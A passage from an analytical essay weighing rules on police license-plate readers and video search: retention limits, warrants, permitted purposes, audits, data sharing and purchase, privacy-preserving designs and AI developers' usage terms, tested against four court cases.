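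In *Automated License Plate Reader (ALPR) Success Stories from Virginia*, the Virginia Association of Chiefs of Police lists individual investigations that it believes a limit of eight hours or eight days would have harmed. In one, police identified a burglar's vehicle with a search four days after the crime. In another, detectives looking for a stolen trailer used the full 30 days of records to discover that the suspect kept switching between fake and stolen plates.

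The burglary search would have worked under Austin's seven-day limit. The trailer case is less clear, because a 21-day limit would have removed up to nine days of sightings and might have hidden the pattern. The association picked its examples to make a point, so they can't show how often such cases occur.

Defenders of short limits can reply that laws like Virginia's let detectives keep what they find if they search in time. The limits therefore mainly hinder investigations of crimes that victims report late and of suspects whom police identify months later. The California auditor accepts that an image of any age could be useful in a murder case.

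Britain tries to limit access to old number-plate records without deleting them. According to the Home Office's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (2025), most staff with access to the national plate database may search only the latest 90 days of its 12-month archive, and older records require authorization. At about 90 million plate reads a day, the archive holds about 33 billion. Keeping the older records preserves evidence for serious cases, but a later government could quickly relax the access rule and search the whole archive, which it could not do if police had deleted those records.

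### Whether judges can keep up with cheap searches

A warrant requirement leaves the archive intact and makes police justify searching it. EPIC's *Brief of Amicus Curiae Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026), filed in the Norfolk appeal, calls a warrant "the proper first obstacle" to such pervasive surveillance. EFF found searches for a wide range of purposes in Flock's logs and blames the lack of a warrant requirement. That is plausible, but the logs only record what police do without the requirement, so they can't show how much a requirement would change.

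Judges could have enough time to review plate searches if they approved each investigation rather than each search. In Lexington, Kentucky, 206 people ran 8,056 plate searches in July 2024, according to Richardson (2024), in *Quarterly Flock Audit*. At 15 minutes per search, reviewing them all would take about 2,000 hours, or the full working time of 13 judges for that month. The searches listed only 1,095 different reasons. If each reason was a separate investigation that needed one approval, the reviews would take about 270 hours, which two judges could manage. This estimate is rough because a reason such as "theft" may cover several cases.

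Whether each search or each target needs approval therefore matters a great deal. WHRO's *Virginia police search vehicle surveillance data 24/7. ‘Why?’ isn’t always clear* (2026) describes how Norfolk officers ran nearly 900 searches on July 1, 2025, for one Mercedes whose driver had struck an officer while fleeing. Requiring a warrant for each search would have been impractical. One warrant for the car would have covered them all, and the usual exception for emergencies might have made even that unnecessary.

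AI makes the problem worse because it reduces the work of running a search but not the work of reviewing one. If an AI assistant tries 50 wordings of a detective's question, a rule that requires approval for each query becomes unworkable. Requiring approval for each investigation still works if the approval names the vehicle, the places and the dates, but broader approvals give less protection. For example, a warrant for all sightings of a car over three weeks, issued by a judge who has heard only the officer's side, lets police reconstruct the driver's routine.

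EPIC's brief also describes systems that flag patterns without a traditional query. If software flags a driver because the car's movements look suspicious, no officer has made a query that a judge could refuse to authorize. A warrant rule would have to cover the automatic analysis too, or police could avoid it by letting the software search first.

### A warrant for a description

A warrant for one license plate is easy to make particular, but a search for "man with a red backpack" may return anyone who fits. The number of matches depends on how many cameras and hours the search covers. Suppose the description fits one person in 1,000. Five cameras that each film 500 people an hour would record 5,000 sightings in two hours, and about five would match. A thousand cameras that each film 100 people an hour would record 72 million sightings in a month, and about 72,000 would match.

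A judge could limit which cameras and hours the search covers and require evidence for each part of the description, such as a witness who saw the backpack. The warrant could also cap the number of results and keep faces blurred until the officer explains which image fits the other evidence. If no image fits, the officer would have to stop.

Officers will still want to rephrase a search that fails. A warrant could let them describe the same person in different words, as long as somebody can check the wording afterwards. Flock's logs already have a field for the text that officers type, according to *How to Request Audit Logs*, a guide from Have I Been Flocked?, a site that collects such logs.

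This kind of warrant partly answers the objection that defeated the tower dump applications in Mississippi, which was that phone companies would have had to search all their customers' records. Video software can select two hours of footage from five cameras before it compares any images, so it does not have to search the rest of the archive. It would still examine everyone who passed those cameras during those hours, and a judge who demands probable cause for each person would refuse the warrant.

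A precise request can also have a bad purpose. A request to identify "everyone wearing this campaign's T-shirt at noon in the square" is very specific, but it gives no reason to think that any of those people committed a crime.

### Permitted purposes

Virginia's statute addresses that problem by forbidding police to track people for the content of lawful speech. It also permits archive searches and live alerts for different purposes. Officers may search the archive while investigating any crime under state or local law, or to find missing people and people associated with human trafficking. Live alerts cover missing people, trafficking, outstanding warrants, stolen vehicles and stolen plates. A detective investigating a minor theft can therefore search three weeks of records, but the alert list has no general category for suspects.

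The statute's reasonable suspicion standard applies to the crime, not the driver, so a shooting would justify looking up everyone who passed a nearby camera. The statute also exempts tolling and parking systems, and private companies that use plate readers for purposes other than criminal justice.

Willful misuse is a misdemeanor, and state prosecutors can't use evidence from a forbidden search. Both penalties have gaps. Excluding evidence helps only people whom the state prosecutes, and the statute's wording binds the state but not federal prosecutors, who brought the charges in *Kyle*. Oregon's 2026 law lets residents sue companies that sell or otherwise misuse plate data, as Nanguneri (2026) reports in *A new Oregon law regulates police use of license plate readers*. This gives people who are never charged a way to go to court, though the remedy is against companies.

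A list of permitted purposes works only if officers state theirs honestly. WHRO's newsroom examined 200,000 searches that Virginia police ran between July and October 2025, just after the statute took effect. Officers looking for the Mercedes gave reasons that included "123", "inv" and "NPD". For more than 1,800 searches, officers gave some version of "suspicious" or "suspect" as the reason. One deputy in Northampton County used such reasons in more than 500 searches for over 100 plates. The sheriff admitted that the wording was too general but said the deputy had been investigating drug dealing. Both statements may be true, but outsiders cannot confirm that from the log.

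### Logs and who reads them

Every large plate system records its searches, and audits of those records have found problems. FOX 10 Phoenix's *SFPD audit shows Flock cameras accessed on behalf of federal, out-of-state agencies* reports that San Francisco police found agencies had accessed the city's data 300 times on behalf of federal and out-of-state authorities, in violation of state law. The Austin Chronicle's *Emails Reveal Improper Use by APD of License Plate Reader Program* reports that in one quarter of 2025, more than 20 percent of Austin's searches had neither a case number nor a clear permitted reason, up from 11 percent in the third quarter of 2024. The Austin figures became public while the city council was considering whether to renew the program.

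Search logs deter little misuse if nobody reads them. The California auditor found that the four agencies it examined did little or no auditing of plate searches and so could not know whether anyone had misused the system. Auditing is difficult partly because there are so many searches. Gadget Review's *Police License Plate Searches Leak Into Public Search Results* counts more than 184 million Flock searches in logs that the public has obtained. Reading them at one a minute would take about three million hours.

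Auditors therefore have to choose which searches to examine. The Lexington Police Department (2024) reviewed cases in which one user had searched for the same plate more than ten times, and concluded that those searches belonged to ongoing investigations. This method would catch a stalker like the Kansas police chief, who made 228 searches, but it would miss an officer who looked up an ex-wife twice, as well as the two searches in *Kyle*.

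Random checks would close some of that gap. An auditor who randomly picks 1 percent of searches has a 1 percent chance of picking any particular improper search, but about a 90 percent chance of picking at least one of 228 improper searches. In Lexington, the auditor would compare 80 searches a month with the case files. At 15 minutes each, this would take 20 hours, a modest workload for a department with 125 cameras.

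The auditor should also be independent. Virginia State Police's *ALPR Auditing Guidelines* (2025) has police departments conduct audits every 30 days using data from their own vendor. FOX6's *Milwaukee police audit shows Flock camera uses, possible misuse* quotes Flock's assurance that nobody can alter its audit log. That addresses tampering, but not whether a department wants to find misconduct. Virginia's statute also exempts the logs from the state's public records law, so journalists can't count on getting the records that revealed the vague reasons. A lawyer for the Norfolk plaintiffs told WHRO that the law limits the accountability it was meant to create.

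### Sharing data and buying it

Limits on sharing address a weakness in all the local rules, which is that another town's officers may not follow them. Even a statewide ban may not stop sharing. WHRO found that Virginia agencies had apparently shared data with 800 out-of-state agencies after the state's ban on doing so took effect. In a state survey, 20 of the 159 departments with plate readers still allowed out-of-state access. The head of the state's police chiefs' association said some departments were unsure whether Flock had automatically switched off sharing.

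Software settings can matter more than the law in controlling access to data. Gadget Review reports that more than 250 outside agencies ran an estimated 600,000 searches of data held by Mountain View, California, without the city's permission. The city shut down all 30 cameras in February 2026. Years earlier, the California auditor had described a similar problem in Marin. Marin's administrator checked a list in the vendor's software and saw no immigration agencies. Eight months later the list included three, because the software had previously hidden inactive accounts.

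Connecticut's law bars police from sharing plate data with out-of-state agencies that use it for immigration enforcement, according to Napack's *New Conn. law bars LE from sharing LPR data for immigration enforcement*. New Mexico also restricted sharing in 2026. The Albuquerque Journal says a supporter of that law cited a Texas sheriff's office that had searched New Mexico cameras for a woman who had an abortion. Such laws require police to know why another agency wants the data. San Francisco's experience suggests that an officer inside the state may also run the search as a favor to an outside agency.

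Police can cooperate without opening the whole archive. Los Angeles shared plate images with 58 agencies in its region, each under a formal agreement, while Sacramento had approved sharing with more than 1,100. Police defend wide sharing by saying that criminals cross borders, and Marin's administrator told the auditor that it helps solve crimes.

Governments can avoid most of these rules, and perhaps the warrant requirement in *Chatrie*, by buying data. Agencies argue that a data broker sells them phone location records voluntarily and that any customer could buy the same data. In April 2024, the US House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped police and intelligence agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court's permission to get, but the Senate did not pass it. Montana adopted a similar ban for its own police in 2025.

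Retention limits on police don't apply to brokers either. Virginia requires plate reader vendors to promise not to sell the data they collect for police, but the statute doesn't bar police from buying records from a private company whose cameras the statute exempts. A repossession company, for example, might keep plate records for years.

### Systems with no central archive

Some designs prevent archive searches without relying on officers' restraint. In the simplest, each camera receives the hotlist, compares passing plates against it and discards everything that doesn't match. New Hampshire's three-minute rule has almost this effect, and when Google changed how it stored location data, it also removed a central archive. Without an archive, police can't find out which cars or phones left the scene of a shooting an hour earlier.

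Cryptography can preserve one kind of archive search while exposing far fewer people. In *Catching Bandits and Only Bandits* (2014), Aaron Segal, Bryan Ford and Joan Feigenbaum proposed a way to find phones that appeared at several crime scenes without showing police all the others. It works roughly like this:

1. The phone company encrypts the list of phones at each scene.
2. Several independent agencies, such as the police and a court, each add another layer of encryption with their own secret key.
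3. The order of the layers makes no difference, so the same phone produces the same final code on every list.
4. The agencies compare the codes and jointly decrypt only those that appear on all the lists.

No single agency can read the rest. If 5,000 phones connected at each of three scenes and only one appeared at all of them, police would learn only that phone's number. This greatly reduces what police learn about bystanders, but it wouldn't satisfy a judge who objects to searching everyone's records at all, and it doesn't help when there is only one crime scene, as in *Chatrie*.

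These designs last only as long as the system's operators keep them. A software update could make every camera start uploading its images. Cities that rely on such a design need a contract that forbids the change and an inspector who can check what the cameras send.

### Terms set by AI developers

Companies that supply general-purpose AI models also restrict surveillance. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies forbade real-time remote biometric identification in public places for law enforcement, in wording that closely follows the AI Act's rule on live use. They also forbade building facial recognition databases without people's consent. Anthropic's policy at the time banned using its models to track someone's location without consent, including through facial recognition, whether the tracking was live or retrospective.

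The companies enforce these terms themselves by watching for violations and closing accounts. If police track someone in breach of the terms, that person normally has no contract to sue under. A police supplier can also avoid the terms by running an openly available model on its own computers, and video search needs only fairly small models.

In early 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department tested whether a developer could hold a customer to such limits. The department wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February its chief executive, Dario Amodei, in effect applied the mosaic theory to purchased data. He argued that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI could combine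 them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. The department answered that it had no interest in unlawful surveillance and that a supplier should not decide which lawful uses to allow.

President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. OpenAI made its own agreement with the department and soon added wording against deliberate domestic surveillance, including surveillance that uses commercially acquired personal data.

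The government's objection has some merit, because voters can't remove a company's executives or amend its terms. But requiring only that use be lawful is a weak limit where the law lets agencies buy information they would need a warrant to demand. A contract can set stricter limits only while the customer accepts them, and a customer that doesn't can look for another supplier.

### The rules applied to four cases

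The table shows whether each rule would have changed what police learned or did if they had obeyed it. For the Norfolk drivers, whom police never looked up, it shows whether the rule would have changed the record of their movements.

| Rule | *Chatrie* | *Kyle* | Norfolk | *Glukhin* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on live use alone | No | No | No | Partly: no live search in the metro, but police would still have had his name |
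| Three-minute retention | Yes | Yes | Yes | No: police found his picture on Telegram |
| 21-day retention | Probably: police got the warrant on day 25 | No: about 35 of the 50 sightings would remain | Slightly: 42 to 63 sightings instead of 60 to 90 | No |
| Warrant for each investigation | No: police had one | Yes: the deputy lacked probable cause | No, but police would need one to search | Only with an independent judge |
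| Listed purposes | No: robbery would qualify | Yes, under Virginia's standard | No | Yes, if the list excluded peaceful protest |
| Logs and outside audit | No | No, though an audit might have found the search later | No | No, but he could have proved how police found him |
| Limits on sharing | No | Yes: most out-of-state sightings would disappear | No, but fewer officers could search it | No |
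| No central archive | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Police in *Chatrie* could have asked Google before day 21 to preserve its records, and a stricter warrant might have made them return to the magistrate before getting more data about nine users. In *Kyle*, the judge excluded the evidence anyway, so a clear warrant rule would mainly have prevented the search. AI developers' terms and bans on buying data would probably have changed none of the four cases, because police used other methods.

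The choice of cases tilts the comparison against the ban on live use, since three of the four concern archives. If the table covered the Metropolitan Police's 962 arrests from live cameras, the ban would have affected every one, while a 21-day retention limit would have affected almost none.

Limits that change the outcome of a case also don't always improve it. Under a three-minute limit, police might never have found the man who robbed the credit union in Midlothian. The warrant rule has a similar drawback in *Kyle*, where the deputy did find drugs. Police can fairly count both as lost cases. Supporters of the limits have to argue that protecting everyone else in those archives justifies the losses, which is easier to argue in *Kyle*, where the deputy had almost no reason to look.
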